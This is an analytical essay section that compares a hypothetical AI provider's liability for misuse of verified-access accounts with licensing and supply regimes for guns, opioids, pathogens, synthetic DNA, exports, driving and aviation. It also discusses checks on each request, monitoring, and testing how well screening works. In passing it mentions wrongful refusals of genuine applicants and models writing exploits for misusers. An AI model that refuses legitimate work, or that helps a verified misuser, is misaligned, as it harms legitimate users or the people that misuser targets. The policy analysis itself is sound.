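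The judgment treats knowingly helping a wrongdoer and failing to prevent the wrong as separate charges, which are easily confused in Calder's case. Evidence of a serious risk may not prove that Calder knowingly helped the attacker in case D, but it may be ample to show that Calder should have closed the account. The distinction applies more readily to the moral question than to the legal one, because the duty to prevent genocide comes from a treaty, and no treaty or statute imposes a similar duty on AI companies in general.

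### Driving and flying licences

People rarely blame a licensing authority when a licensed driver runs someone over on purpose. Part of the reason is that a driving test assesses a person's ability to drive, not their intentions. But Calder could also say that its employment checks don't assess intentions. Other features of the licence explain more.

The licensing authority permits people to drive but doesn't supply their cars. It must license everyone who meets the legal conditions, earns nothing from each additional driver, and doesn't see their journeys. Legislatures set the conditions in public and have decided on everybody's behalf that the benefits of driving justify the deaths. Many American states also protect their agencies from lawsuits over issuing licences. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was immune from a lawsuit over its certification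 of an aircraft whose poorly protected waste bin had caused a fire, because the agency had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work as a matter of policy.

In aviation, one body licenses pilots and another teaches them. The FAA had licensed several of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 as pilots, and two of them had trained at a school in Florida that did not know their plans. Few people regarded the FAA or the school as an assistor. A month before the attacks, staff at a flight school in Minnesota became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had paid largely in cash and wanted to learn to fly a large jet despite having little experience. They reported him, and the FBI arrested him. If they had kept teaching him for the fees, their position would have resembled Calder's in case D. An AI provider is more like the flight school than the FAA, because it supplies the ability and sees its customer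 at work.

A person can also keep a licence after becoming unfit to hold it. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a licensed Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline, and the doctors did not report it because of patient confidentiality. Victims' relatives sued Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa. A German appeal court rejected the claim in 2021 because the state, not the airline, was responsible for the medical supervision of pilots. Calder couldn't make this argument about its testers, since no state body supervises them.

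### How verified access compares

| Regime | Who sets eligibility | Who checks | What the check covers | What the checker owes after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun sales | Congress and the states | The dealer and the FBI | Recorded history on the day of sale | Dealer liable if it broke the law or should have seen the danger; the government has paid for missing records |
| Opioid prescriptions | Medical boards and the DEA | The doctor, then the pharmacist | Medical need for each prescription | Penalties for knowingly prescribing or supplying without need |
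| Select agents | Federal government | The FBI and the laboratory | Legal bars, and suitability for the worst agents | The government has paid a settlement |
| Synthetic DNA | Mostly the sellers, now partly the government | The seller | The sequence, the buyer and the purpose | No settled rule |
| Sensitive exports | Governments | The exporter and the licensing office | The buyer, destination and stated use | Penalties for knowing of misuse or ignoring red flags |
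| Driving | Legislatures | An examiner | Skill and some health conditions | Almost nothing |
| Verified access | The provider | The provider, its contractors and customers' administrators | Identity, some evidence of competence, and promises | Unsettled |

The regimes developed separately and cover very different goods, but they agree on several points that apply to Calder. A supplier who made a sensible check and saw no sign of trouble is usually protected, even if the customer turns out to be a murderer, and this helps Calder in case B. The supplier loses that protection once he learns something specific, whether from a mother's telephone call, a pharmacy's sudden demand for more pills or a baker's strange order, and this counts against Calder in case D. A supplier may also take consistent documents at face value until something about them doesn't fit, which is a workable standard for case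 A. That standard should get stricter as the danger increases, as it does for the worst pathogens.

Two of the regimes also check each transaction. The pharmacist looks at every prescription, and the DNA seller looks at every order, however well it knows the buyer. A verified account works more like a driving licence, because the tester is verified once and can then ask for whatever the account's tier allows. Monitoring partly makes up for the lack of a check on each request, but it mostly happens after the model has answered. These regimes therefore strengthen the case for having testers identify the target and the owner's permission before the model helps, at least with the most dangerous requests. The checks on guns and DNA suggest that this is usually little trouble, since an honest customer has the answer ready.

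Calder can't claim the immunity of a licensing office or the protection of a gun dealer, because both depend on a division of labour that verified access lacks. When the Texas shop sold the rifle, Congress had written the list of barred buyers and the FBI had said the sale could go ahead, so the shop's own judgment played little part. Calder writes its own conditions, judges the applicant and collects the fee. If the conditions are foolish, as they would be if Calder accepted a screenshot as proof of employment, Calder is at fault. Anthropic's top tier, where the government takes part in the review, is closer to the division of labour that protects gun dealers, and a provider that wants similar protection has a reason to ask for outside rules.

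AI providers have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the people they screen, as pharmacies and DNA synthesis firms do. The history of those industries suggests that competition weakens voluntary checks, and that a regulator has to be able to test the companies doing the screening as well as their customers. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI regularly submits false applications to see how many get through, as Esvelt's team did with DNA orders. Such a test would be cheap, and if it included genuine applicants it would also measure the wrongful refusals that defenders complain about.

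The largest difference between Calder and these suppliers is control after the sale. A dealer can't take back a gun, an exporter can't recall a shipment, and a DNA firm can't retrieve what it has sent, so they have to put nearly all their care into the moment of supply. Calder supplies the capability afresh with every answer and can stop within minutes. This makes a somewhat lighter check at the start defensible, because Calder can correct a mistake before the misuser has finished. It also means that Calder can't treat approval as the end of its part, as a gun dealer reasonably can treat a sale.

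Control has limits, however. Calder can withdraw access but cannot take back an exploit that its model has already written, and a virologist who has read a dangerous answer will remember it. When a single answer may be enough to cause a disaster, the provider is in the same position as the DNA seller and has to rely mostly on the check at the start.
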